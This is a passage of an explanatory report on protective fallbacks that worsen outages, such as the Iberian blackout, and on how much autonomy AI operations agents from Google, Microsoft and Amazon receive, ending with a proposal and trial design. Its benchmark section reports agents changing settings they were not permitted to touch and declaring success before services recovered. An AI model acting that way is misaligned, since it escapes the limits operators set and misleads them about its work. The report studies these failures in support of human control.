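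Shortly after 12:32, the voltage began to climb. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large wind and solar plants had cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so the cut reduced their absorption when more was needed to limit the voltage.

Generators disconnect when the voltage is too high, because high voltage can damage them. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more followed across several provinces within about two seconds, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Every loss removed some reactive power absorption and further reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose for the plants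 still connected.

Some plants disconnected too readily. The panel found that some were set to trip at voltages below the limits in the rules, and that some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The rules also left almost no margin, because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts but required some generators to stay connected only up to that same level. Most of Europe uses an upper limit of 420 kilovolts.

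As the grid lost generation, demand exceeded supply and the frequency fell. At 12:33:19 this triggered automatic load shedding, which cuts off blocks of consumers so that the remaining generators can supply the rest. ENTSO-E found that load shedding couldn't stop the blackout because the underlying problem was overvoltage. Bialek argues that load shedding also pushed the voltage up again, because the disconnected consumers no longer absorbed reactive power.

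EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) supports that argument in general terms, finding that load shedding on a grid with poor voltage control tends to worsen overvoltage and speed up collapse. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with plants in Spain, paid for the review and have an interest in how the blackout is explained, but Bialek's account describes the same physics. Load shedding probably hastened the collapse rather than caused it, because more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation had already gone offline.

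| Protection | What it was meant to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Overvoltage trips at generators | Protect equipment from damage | Drove the cascade, partly because some trips came too early |
| Automatic load shedding | Bring demand back into line with supply | Worked as designed, failed to stop the collapse and probably raised the voltage |
| Automatic separation from France | Keep unstable areas from disturbing the rest of Europe | Cut Spain and Portugal off but protected the wider grid |
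| Shunt reactors | Lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power | Helped until 12:32, but operators had to switch on the rest by hand and ran out of time |

The separation from France was the clearest success. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, protective devices kept generators deeper in the European grid from losing synchronism, their shared rhythm. One connection, a direct-current line, lasted a few seconds longer than the others and kept sending a constant amount of power to France while Spain was running short, which shows how an old setting can become harmful within seconds.

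The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors and defence plans that respond to fast changes in voltage as well as frequency. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices that switched automatically during a seven-second fault helped prevent a collapse, according to EPRI. The panel also wants load shedding to avoid disconnecting rooftop solar panels along with homes, because the grid then loses the panels' power.

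### Conditions that turn a fallback into a hazard

These cases suggest five conditions under which a fallback is likely to deepen an outage.

| Condition | Case | What to look for in a design |
|---|---|---|
| One fault can trigger every copy of the fallback | Facebook's DNS servers | Every health check relies on the same network or database |
| Each withdrawal makes the next more likely | Generators in Spain | The remaining parts have little spare capacity |
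| The response suits a different fault | Load shedding during overvoltage; the Fukushima isolation condensers, whose valves received a signal to close although no pipe had broken | Several faults produce the same trigger |
| The fallback disables the means of reversing it | Facebook's internal tools | Repair tools need the service that withdraws |
| The fallback can spread faster than people can respond, with no limit | The Iberian cascade; AWS's load-balancer failovers in October 2025, until engineers disabled them | Nothing limits the number or rate of withdrawals |

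A single condition can trigger many fallbacks at once. Facebook's servers all withdrew for the same reason at almost the same time, without overloading one another. In Spain, the first few plants may have tripped for different local reasons, but each trip made further trips more likely.

The first condition is the easiest to find before an outage, because engineers can list everything a health check depends on. If the online shop's check makes a test payment, every server will fail the check when the payment provider is slow. The check should test only whether the server itself works. A circuit breaker can handle problems with the payment provider separately.

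### The failures that never happen

These examples make protective fallbacks look worse than they are. When one DNS site loses its connection and withdraws its routes, users reach another site and nobody writes a report. Outages in which the safeguard did harm get investigations and news coverage.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each of a company's DNS sites loses its connection twice a year for half an hour. Without automatic withdrawal, each user would lose about 60 minutes of service a year. Suppose also that once every ten years all the sites withdraw together, which lengthens a global outage by three hours. That adds an average of 18 minutes of downtime per user per year. With these figures, the safeguard prevents more than three times as much downtime as it causes.

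The company could do even better by letting no more than ten sites withdraw at once. Separate faults would rarely affect more than ten sites at once, so this limit would keep nearly all of the 60 minutes and avoid most of the 18. This is a strong argument for limiting such safeguards instead of removing them.

Generator protection can be defended on similar grounds. A plant that stays connected at a dangerous voltage may be damaged and unavailable when operators try to restart the grid. The sensible correction is to set the trip points properly and add short delays where the equipment can tolerate them.

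Companies can replace invented figures like these with real ones by recording every automatic withdrawal, including those that users never notice. According to Power Magazine, the ENTSO-E panel recommends a similar practice for power grids, in which operators check what happened after every unexpected generator trip in normal operation to find faulty settings before a large disturbance occurs.

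## What AI operations agents may do without approval

Facebook's DNS servers withdrew under a fixed rule that did not depend on whether other sites had the same problem. An AI operations agent is a system, built on a language model, that investigates production incidents and may act on them. It can consider the wider situation before it responds, but it can also misread it, so a company that runs one has to decide which actions need a human's approval.

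### From alert to check

Suppose the online shop had such an agent. When the alert fires at 2:40 a.m., the agent gathers evidence with tools that can read data but not change it. It compares error rates on servers running the old and new checkout software, looks up recent changes and searches records of past incidents. It then forms a hypothesis, such as that the new release is causing the errors, and tests it. If servers running the old version fail just as often, the release probably isn't the cause.

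The agent next proposes an action with an exact target, such as taking two particular servers out of use. Once a person or an automatic rule approves the action, software carries it out and the agent checks whether errors have fallen. If they haven't, the agent investigates again or pages an engineer with its findings. Only carrying out the action changes the system, so the other steps need little supervision, as long as the agent's queries don't overload an already struggling service.

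Google has a separate tool for the first step, called AI Alert. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how it intercepts an alert before a human sees it and spends about two minutes querying many data sources at once. It adds its findings to the alert, with links to the original data, and can't change anything in the live system.

### Google's levels of autonomy

Google sorts its tools into five levels according to how much they leave to humans. Monitoring is automatic at every level.

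| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Plans and adapts over several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1, assisted | AI | Human | Human | Human |
| L2, partial autonomy | AI | Human | AI | Human |
| L3, high autonomy | AI | AI | AI | Human |
| L4, full autonomy | AI | AI | AI | AI |

An L3 agent may act alone only in specific, well-defined situations. An L4 agent would manage an unfamiliar incident to the end, trying a second action if the first failed and reversing any that did harm.

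AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to alerts, needs human approval for critical operations (L2) but acts alone on minor incidents (L3). It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents, and then chooses an action. After acting, it waits for a set time, then stops if the alert has cleared or investigates again if it hasn't. The on-call engineer can follow its reasoning on screen and redirect it at any step.

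An agent moves from L2 to L3 for a particular kind of incident only after a statistically significant record of success. Google compares its choices with those of human experts and counts an action as correct only if every detail matches, including the program and version to roll back. An agent whose true rate of harmful proposals was 1% would have only a 5% chance of making none in 300 incidents. After 30 incidents, a clean record would rule out only rates above about 10%. Routine failures happen often enough to provide 300 cases fairly quickly, but large outages don't, so an agent may earn autonomy mainly for routine failures, where autonomy matters least.

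AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often it was right, how many actions it took without human approval, or how Google distinguishes minor from critical.

### A separate layer for carrying out actions

AI Operator can change Google's systems only by sending requests to Actus, a control layer that applies the same fixed rules to humans and agents. The agent has an identity separate from any engineer's and gets access only when it needs it.

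Suppose the agent tries to drain a location, which means moving its traffic elsewhere. It chooses this action from a list of approved tools, and Actus turns the request into an exact plan. Actus then predicts the plan's effects in a dry run, which changes nothing, and checks that the action relates to an open incident, that no other action conflicts with it and that the remaining locations have enough capacity. If three equal locations each run at 60% of capacity, draining one raises the other two to 90%. At a regional peak of 75%, draining one would raise them to about 113%. Actus also limits how many such actions can happen across the company in a given time, which guards against mass withdrawals like the one at Facebook.

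If the risk is high or the system is in an unusual state, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks a human to approve it. This is sensible for a single request, but a large outage could cause many approval requests at once, as the San Francisco blackout did for Waymo's operators. Google could decide in advance which requests matter most.

Engineers can also press a "Red Button" that pauses all agent actions in progress, blocks new ones or withdraws L3 permission everywhere. A pause leaves completed steps in place, so if an agent has moved half of a location's traffic, someone still has to decide whether to finish the move or undo it.

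Google's approval rules depend on the risk of the action and the seriousness of the incident, not on whether the action is a hold or a repair. Google calls both "mitigation". Actus's tools include draining a location and adding capacity, which are typical holding moves that don't require a diagnosis. But AI Operator chooses an action only after looking for the root cause, and it escalates if it can't find one. So it has no stated way to hold while the cause is unknown, which is when a hold is most useful.

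### What Google has measured

Google's published results concern tools that help humans. One tool, Incident Hypothesis, suggests a likely cause and ways to verify it. In a controlled comparison, it reduced the average time responders took to bring an incident's effects under control (mean time to mitigate) by 10%. Another tool, Investigation Dashboards, gathers relevant graphs and runs automatic checks. It reduced mean time to mitigate by about 44%, but only for incidents that the dashboards support.

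If responders normally took an hour, these results would mean they took 54 minutes with the first tool and about 34 with the second. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how they made the comparison, so the second figure may partly reflect easier incidents. More importantly, neither figure measures autonomous action, because humans chose and approved the response. The results therefore don't show how often an agent acting alone would have made things worse.

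### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft sells customers of its Azure cloud an agent for site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large services running. According to Microsoft, the agent can run almost any command a person could run with Azure's command-line tool. Commands that only read data run immediately. Whether commands that change something also run immediately depends on the agent's permissions and run mode.

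The agent starts with read access only, and the customer must grant it permission to make changes. Microsoft recommends starting with a single resource. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two modes. In Review mode, the default, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft recommends Autonomous mode for non-production systems and for trusted, recurring tasks.

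Customers should check the setting on each incident response plan. *Run modes*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation on another website, lists Autonomous as the default for such plans, which may reflect a different version of the product. An autonomous agent with only read access still can't make a change by itself. Microsoft explains that the agent asks an administrator to authorise the change with their own credentials and doesn't keep that access afterwards.

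Review mode has two practical weaknesses. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* states that only administrators can approve actions, so the on-call engineer needs that role or must wake someone who has it. The built-in approval step also covers only Azure infrastructure, so an agent may be able to deploy code without approval by starting a workflow in another tool, which could do just as much harm. Microsoft offers separate approval policies for tools, and customers would be wise to use them for any tool that can alter production.

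In both modes, the agent will not delete resources, use commands for Azure's store of passwords and keys, or modify a resource locked as read-only. Otherwise, Microsoft does not distinguish between holds and repairs. Restarting an application, resizing a server and giving someone new permissions are all "write" commands. A customer can make the distinction by giving the agent a custom role that allows only certain actions, such as adding servers.

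In Microsoft's own example, an application is using 94% of its memory at 3:47 a.m., and use has been climbing since 1:30. The agent proposes a restart because one worked last time. An engineer approves, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. But a restart doesn't fix a memory leak, so it may be only a hold. If a leak caused the climb and memory use was near 42% when the climb began, use would reach 94% again shortly after 6 a.m. An agent that treated the restart as a hold would save the memory contents before restarting and leave the incident open with a deadline.

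### Amazon's AWS Ops Agent

Amazon's Ops Agent, which AWS recently renamed from DevOps Agent, gives humans more control over changes. It starts investigating when an alert arrives and proposes a plan, but changes nothing until someone approves.

As late as December 2025, AWS advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent became able to make changes on 25 August 2026. By default, it can still take only read-only actions. To allow changes, a customer must create a role that sets the upper limit on what the agent can do, then switch on agent actions. Even then, each change needs its own approval.

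Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the process on two deliberately broken systems. In the first, a database had lost the firewall rule that let an application reach it. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule but couldn't carry it out, because the operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for permission to add it, Takayama approved, and the application recovered. Two demonstrations can't establish a success rate, but they show that both the list and the approval step limit what the agent can do. When someone approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and resource, however broad the agent's role is.

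Even with approval, the agent won't delete resources, change the boundaries on its own permissions or start a program with a role that might indirectly give it more access. Blocking the deletion of a whole database doesn't necessarily prevent someone from erasing the records inside it, so neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's rule fully protects against a loss like the one in the Replit incident.

When AWS proposes a change, it also proposes steps for reversing it. AWS's *Document history* shows that on 2 December 2026 the company added instructions for running a plan one stage at a time, stopping it and rolling back its changes. This lets an engineer approve a small step, watch the result and decide whether to continue.

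AWS requires approval for both holds and repairs. According to an AWS blog post, the agent can look up feature flags, which turn parts of an application on or off, and recommend using them to contain an incident. Switching off the online shop's recommendations would be a hold of this kind, but the agent would still have to wait for a human to approve it. The list of supported actions doesn't separate holds from repairs either, because in Takayama's test it blocked one repair and allowed another.

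| | Google's AI Operator | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for changes | Depends on the incident and the risk | Read access only; Review mode | Off |
| Changes it can make without approval | Approved types of action in minor incidents | Any infrastructure change its permissions allow, in Autonomous mode | None |
| Examples of fixed limits | Capacity checks and rate limits | No deletions or access to stored keys | No deletions or changes to permission boundaries |
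| Separate rules for holds and repairs | No | No | No |

### Undoing failed actions

Some researchers try to make autonomous repair safer by having the agent undo changes that don't work. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* describes STRATUS (2025), which divides the work among several agents that detect, diagnose and repair failures. A state machine, a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them, controls which agent acts when. STRATUS treats each attempted repair as a transaction. If the repair leaves the service in worse condition, the system reverses the changes and tries something else. Its designers call this property transactional no-regression.

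In benchmark tests, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. This is encouraging, but its success rate could still be low, since an increase from 20% to 30% would be a 1.5-fold improvement. The evidence for undoing agents' actions comes mainly from test systems, where a failed attempt harms nobody.

Being able to undo a repair makes it more like a hold, because a wrong diagnosis does less harm and the operator keeps other options. But a wrong repair can still cause losses before the agent reverses it. If it raises the shop's losses from 100 to 150 units a minute for five minutes, the shop loses an extra 250 units even though its settings are restored. An agent also can't undo a customer's payment or recover data that has no copy. And it needs to watch for long enough to notice the harm, which Azure Front Door's health checks did not do.

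In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), one agent can only read data and diagnose, while another writes a repair plan limited to seven types of action. A small program checks the plan's scope and looks for conflicts. If it rejects the plan, it returns the reason, and the planning agent has up to three attempts. A third agent then reviews the accepted plan. This design doesn't rely on the planning agent to follow instructions, because that agent has no way to express a forbidden action, though it can still choose a permitted action that is wrong for the incident.

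### Benchmark results

Agents have improved quickly at diagnosing incidents but remain unreliable. In *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025), agents resolved 11.4% of the site reliability scenarios. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) uses 59 recorded incidents to test diagnosis alone. An agent scores zero if it misses any root cause and loses points for naming things that weren't causes. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2% in late November, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. In autumn 2026, *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 tasks that involved repairing live systems. GPT-6 Astra did best, at about 64%.

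The failures in Incident-Arena are more useful than the scores for deciding what an agent may do alone. In 448 of 3,000 runs, or about 15%, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change, most often in a part of the system unrelated to the fault. Fu and colleagues cite two studies that found similar problems. In one, coding agents with incomplete instructions overstepped their limits in 56% to 68% of runs. In the other, 40% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. A company therefore can't rely on an accurate diagnosis, or on written instructions, to keep an agent's actions safe.

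Agents also had trouble knowing when to stop. In 1,638 runs they made every change in the reference solution, but they passed only 59% of those runs. About half of the failures came from declaring success before the service had recovered, for example while a queue was still draining. In most of the other failures, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by changing a setting again after getting it right. Agents passed 70% of the time when they made no further changes after the full fix and 53% of the time when they made more. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap.

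In 782 failed runs, the repair worked when the agent declared success but failed after a restart or the next trigger. AI Operator's check ends when the alert clears, so it could miss these later failures. A second check after a longer wait would catch some of them, and an agent could run it without permission to make changes.

These benchmarks provide little evidence of how well agents use safe holding states. Incident-Arena marks temporary measures such as blocking traffic as failures because it requires a lasting repair. Every task also contains a real fault, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would act on a false alarm. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) counts actions outside the affected part of the system and attempts at forbidden operations. A benchmark for holding states would also need to measure how much harm the agent prevented while the cause was unknown, and whether engineers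 could later restore normal service.

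## Whether agents should hold freely and leave repairs to humans

Google, Microsoft and Amazon don't separate holds from repairs when they decide what an agent may do. A company could instead let its agent enter any hold on an approved list without asking, as long as it pages a human at the same time. The agent could also diagnose the fault and prepare a repair, but only a human could decide to carry it out.

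### Who already does something similar

No well-known operations agent seems to follow this exact rule. The closest practice is in computer security, where Microsoft's Defender software can cut a workstation off from the network when it detects with high confidence that an attacker controls the machine. Microsoft describes an attack on the company QNET in which Defender isolated the device 128 seconds after the first alert and left QNET's staff to find the cause and do the repair. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation ends automatically after a set period and that staff can end it sooner.

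AWS's *Zonal autoshift in ARC* describes a hold that customers authorise in advance. When AWS detects trouble in one availability zone, it moves the customer's traffic to the others, then moves it back when the zone recovers. AWS doesn't check the customer's own servers first, so it sometimes moves traffic away from servers that are working. It accepts these false holds for faster recovery.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) proposes similar rules for an AI system that handles security incidents. The system may take reversible measures, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second AI program has checked the evidence. Irreversible or high-stakes measures need a human's approval. Another passage contradicts these rules by requiring approval for every change to the infrastructure. In tests on recorded attacks, 91% of the system's alarms were correct, but the tests didn't measure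 how much disruption automatic measures would have caused.

Some researchers want agents to have more autonomy. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system that resolves some network incidents by itself and rolls back actions that fail. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes testing each AI-generated repair in a copy of the system, then allowing it in production only if the likely damage is small and a rollback would probably work. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that tests in sandboxes with restricted tasks don't justify broad autonomy in production.

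At the other extreme, AWS used to recommend read-only permissions, and Microsoft still offers a read-only mode for agents that only monitor. A read-only agent can hardly make an outage worse, but the online shop would keep losing orders until somebody woke up.

### Why holds need less supervision

A hold can work even if the agent has misdiagnosed the fault. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes a mistake that the company's AI model, Claude, has made repeatedly. When Claude's servers lose a cache of earlier computations, they have to redo the work, and requests and errors rise together. Each time Palcuie has asked Claude to explain the resulting graphs, it has attributed them to a rise in demand and recommended more servers. Refusing low-priority requests would relieve the servers under either explanation, whereas restoring the cache helps only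 if the cache is the problem.

Palcuie doesn't yet trust language models with incident response, but hopes they can take over generic mitigations so that engineers can work on prevention.

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well risk checks protect against a wrong diagnosis. The researchers injected faults into a test application with 41 services. Before each action, their program estimated how far the effects could spread, how likely a rollback was to work and how uncertain the outcome was. It rejected any action that fell outside the limit for any of these measures.

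The program's rate of failed or harmful actions was 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for a language model without such checks. When the researchers replaced 30% of the diagnoses with random ones, the program's rate rose only to 15.1%. But the program passed more than a third of its decisions to humans, while the language model passed none, so the checks may not account for the whole difference. The experiment didn't test holds separately either.

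Speed is a stronger argument. In the QNET case, Defender took 128 seconds, of which it spent 102 deciding what to do and only 12 carrying out the isolation. The shop's engineer needs 20 minutes. Other holds take longer to work. AWS's *Best practices when you configure zonal autoshift* explains that moving traffic redirects only new connections, and suggests limiting existing ones to, for example, 300 seconds. An agent that checks after one minute may wrongly conclude the hold has failed.

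A company can also limit the loss from a hold in advance. If the shop loses 5 units a minute while recommendations are off, and the agent may keep them off for at most 30 minutes, a needless hold loses the shop at most 150 units. AWS's *Zonal shift in ARC* requires anyone who moves traffic by hand to set an expiry time between one minute and 72 hours, which they can later extend. A repair has no comparable limit, because a faulty database change can go on causing harm after someone reverses it.

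### Holds that become unsafe

A hold that is safe at night may be harmful at peak hours, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out about draining a location. Checking spare capacity before the hold isn't enough, because traffic may rise during it. Three equal locations that each run at 40% of capacity can safely lose one at 4 a.m., but if traffic doubles by 9 a.m., the other two will each need to run at 120%.

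The agent should therefore check the forecast for the whole period of the hold, and the hold should end or change if the forecast proves wrong. AWS also runs a weekly practice shift of about 30 minutes to test whether each application can manage without one zone. Customers can set alarms that prevent a practice run or stop it early. These runs are useful, but one at a quiet hour gives little evidence of how the application would manage at the morning peak. Preconditions also cover only the dangers that someone anticipated.

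### The cost of false holds

Suppose an agent receives 200 alerts a week and 20 of them need a hold. If it wrongly holds on 5% of the other 180, it makes 9 needless holds and at most 20 useful ones, so at least 31% of its holds are needless. Microsoft sets a threshold of 99% precision for isolating a device, meaning that 99 of 100 isolations should be right. To match that with 20 useful holds a week, the agent could make only one needless hold every five weeks, or about 0.1% of the alerts that don't need a hold.

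The benefit disappears when a needless hold costs about 2.2 times what a useful one saves, because the agent makes 20 useful holds and 9 needless ones a week. In the shop's original example, a useful hold saves 700 units and a needless one costs 500. The agent therefore saves 14,000 units a week and wastes 4,500, for a net gain of 9,500. It would break even if each needless hold cost about 1,556 units. If it recognised only half of the cases that need a hold, the break-even cost would fall to 778.

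This calculation compares the agent with doing nothing until an engineer can act. An agent that asks for approval before holding is a stronger alternative. Suppose the engineer rejects every needless hold. Each minute of waiting for approval then loses the shop 60 units per useful hold, or 1,200 a week.

| Time to get approval | Weekly gain if the agent asks first | Weekly gain if it holds at once |
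|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12,800 | 9,500 |
| 3 minutes 45 seconds | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| 5 minutes | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| 10 minutes | 2,000 | 9,500 |

With these figures, the agent should ask before holding during the day if engineers usually answer within three minutes, and hold immediately at night. It should also hold immediately if many requests are already waiting, since approvals can back up as they did for Waymo's cars. The assumption that engineers reject every needless hold favours asking first, but people who receive frequent requests may start approving them without much thought.

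Needless holds also erode trust, as spurious trips do in process plants. The company can record each one and suspend any permission that produces too many. The agent would then have to ask before using that hold until engineers had corrected its settings.

### Hidden faults and crowded holds

A hold may remove the symptom that would have led engineers to the cause. On New Year's Eve, errors began to rise on one of Anthropic's models, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Claude found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. Those accounts belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 that shared an email pattern, and most of the group had never sent a request. The errors looked like a software bug but had exposed an apparent fraud. If an agent had blocked requests with 22 images, the errors would have stopped and engineers might never have looked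 at the accounts.

An agent can reduce this risk by saving examples of the failing requests before it acts, keeping the incident open, and counting blocked requests as failures. These steps preserve the evidence but don't guarantee that anyone will study it, so the agent must still page a human.

A hold can also block the repair, for instance if a freeze stops engineers from deploying a corrected configuration. Engineers need a way around the hold that doesn't depend on the agent. Microsoft keeps an isolated device connected to the security services that staff need to investigate and repair it.

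Several agents may also hold at once. Suppose ten services share a backup location with room for three. If a monitoring fault makes every service look unhealthy, ten agents may each see enough room and move their traffic there. Each check is correct, but together the moves overload the backup. To prevent this, one control program has to reserve capacity as it approves each hold, so that the fourth agent sees that the location is full. Separate agents offer little protection if they all run on the same model, because they may misread the same graph in the same way.

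A fixed limit can be too low in a large outage. For example, ten services may need a hold when the limit is three. A human should then decide which services come next, and the company should rank them in advance so that the decision is quick.

### Telling a hold from a repair

The most difficult objection is that holds and repairs overlap. Mace groups rollbacks with holding moves such as draining traffic. The boundary also varies in security, where Defender isolates a workstation automatically but Vallabhaneni and colleagues class disconnecting a machine as a high-stakes action that needs approval. Both choices can be right, since isolating one office computer does much less harm than disconnecting a server that thousands of people use.

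Even a typical holding move can end an incident. In one of Dai and colleagues' cases, a network fault affected a payment service. A standard runbook, or list of instructions, would have restarted the service, which could have corrupted payments in progress and disrupted six other services. The program rejected the restart as too hard to reverse and drained the service's connections instead. The incident cleared in 52 seconds.

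A company can list specific actions on specific systems and ask whether each would still be acceptable if the leading diagnosis were wrong, without settling these definitions for every case. Pausing a release normally would be, but rolling one back often wouldn't, because the old software may be unable to read new data. If the company wants its agent to roll back a particular service without approval, it should make a separate exception and require stronger evidence.

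Reversibility alone is a poor test of safety. Dai and colleagues cite clearing a cache as a very safe action, with a reversibility score of 0.98 out of 1 and little risk of spreading harm. That may be safe on a quiet service, but on a busy one an empty cache can overload the database within seconds. Engineers should therefore test a hold under realistic load before adding it to the list.

### A permission with limits

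The next table sets out a possible permission for one of the shop's holds.

| Part of the permission | Setting |
|---|---|
| Named action | Queue new orders instead of charging customers at once |
| Live precondition | At least 5% of checkouts have failed for three minutes, and the queue has room for another hour of orders |
| Maximum scope | The checkout in one region, with no change to existing orders |
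| Expiry time | 30 minutes; only a human can extend it |
| Limit on simultaneous holds | Three services across the company; a fourth needs approval |
| If nobody answers | Page a second engineer after 5 minutes; at expiry, close the checkout and keep the queued orders |
| Enforcement | A separate control program checks every condition, makes the change and runs the timer |

If a hold simply expires, the system returns to its earlier state, even if the fault is still there. An isolated computer would rejoin the network, possibly with the attacker's software still on it, and the shop would go back to losing orders. The permission to hold must therefore specify a second safe state for when time runs out. The shop could close its checkout, for example, which would lose sales but avoid taking orders it can no longer store.

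A shortage of engineers shouldn't give the agent more freedom to repair. Dai and colleagues' program passes fewer decisions to humans as they get busier, down to 2.8% when their workload is at 80% of the scale's maximum. That is a reasonable way to decide on holds, but using it for repairs would remove human checks during the largest outages, when a mistake could do the most damage.

The control program has to be separate from the agent because an agent that enforces its own limits may misread them or crash before the hold expires. Google's control layer already makes many of the necessary checks. Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE: Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations*, add that ordinary automation doesn't need replacing if it works well. If the precondition alone determines the right response, a fixed rule can enter the hold without a language model. An agent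 is more useful when it has to choose between several holds or interpret conflicting evidence.

### One incident from start to finish

At 2:40 a.m., the shop's checkouts begin to fail. The agent looks at recent changes, traffic and payment times, and saves the logs and memory of one failing server. It judges the new release to be the most likely cause, with a probability of 60 per cent. By 2:45, the failure rate has been above 5 per cent for three minutes. The agent asks the control program to pause the release, switch off recommendations and queue new orders. All three holds are on the approved list and pass their checks, so the program carries them out and pages the engineer.

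The agent then compares servers on the old and new versions and finds that both fail equally often, so rolling back would probably have changed nothing. The agent also notices that payment requests are timing out and that each server retries them five times, which uses up its connections. Limiting the retries is a repair, because it helps only if this explanation is right. The agent prepares the change but can't deploy it.

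AWS describes a similar arrangement in which its operations agent passes a plan to a coding tool, which writes the fix and submits it for review. A developer approves the change before the usual deployment system applies it.

The engineer logs in at 3:05, reads the evidence and approves a trial on one server. It works, so he approves it for the rest, and by 3:12 new payments are succeeding. He then starts processing the queued orders. New orders are arriving at half the rate the shop can handle, so the 27 minutes of queued orders take about 27 minutes to clear. At 3:39 he turns recommendations back on. The release stays paused until the team reviews the incident in the morning.

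If the first engineer hadn't answered, the control program would have paged a second one at 2:50 and closed the checkout at 3:15. The shop would then have lost new sales, but the agent still wouldn't have been allowed to try its repair.

### An experiment to compare the policies

Researchers could test this proposal by giving the same agent the same incidents under hold-only, approve-everything and full-autonomy permissions. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a suitable starting point, with 90 problems in live test systems, some involving metastable overloads or several faults at once. It can also add brief disturbances that clear up by themselves, which could serve as alerts that don't need a hold. In tests with models from earlier in 2026, agents resolved between 40.4% and 78.5% of the problems.

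To match the earlier example, the experiment would need nine harmless alerts for every real problem. If all 90 problems called for a hold, it would need 810 harmless alerts, and testing each policy once on every alert would take 2,700 runs. The simulated engineers should take as long to answer as real ones do and sometimes approve the wrong action. Some runs should be at peak load, and others should include many alerts at once.

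The main measure should be the total loss from the first alert until the service is normal and its queues are empty. Dai and colleagues counted an action as successful if the system recovered within 60 seconds, which is too short to reveal a failed exit from a hold. Researchers should also record needless holds, pages, lost data, lost evidence and second outages. They should report the worst outcomes as well as the average, because full autonomy might keep losses lowest on a typical night but occasionally destroy data.

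A large company could then run a live trial. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Google has enough incidents to compare operating practices in randomised tests. The company could randomly assign groups of related services to have the agent either hold immediately or ask a human first, starting with low-risk holds. Assigning single incidents would be less reliable, because a hold on one service can affect its neighbours. To test full autonomy, the company could have the agent record the repair it would have made, and engineers could try that repair in a copy of the system.

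The trial should report night and day results separately. If asking first does almost no harm even when engineers are asleep, companies have little reason to let agents hold without approval. If full autonomy reduces losses without causing more severe failures, companies should let agents make some repairs too.
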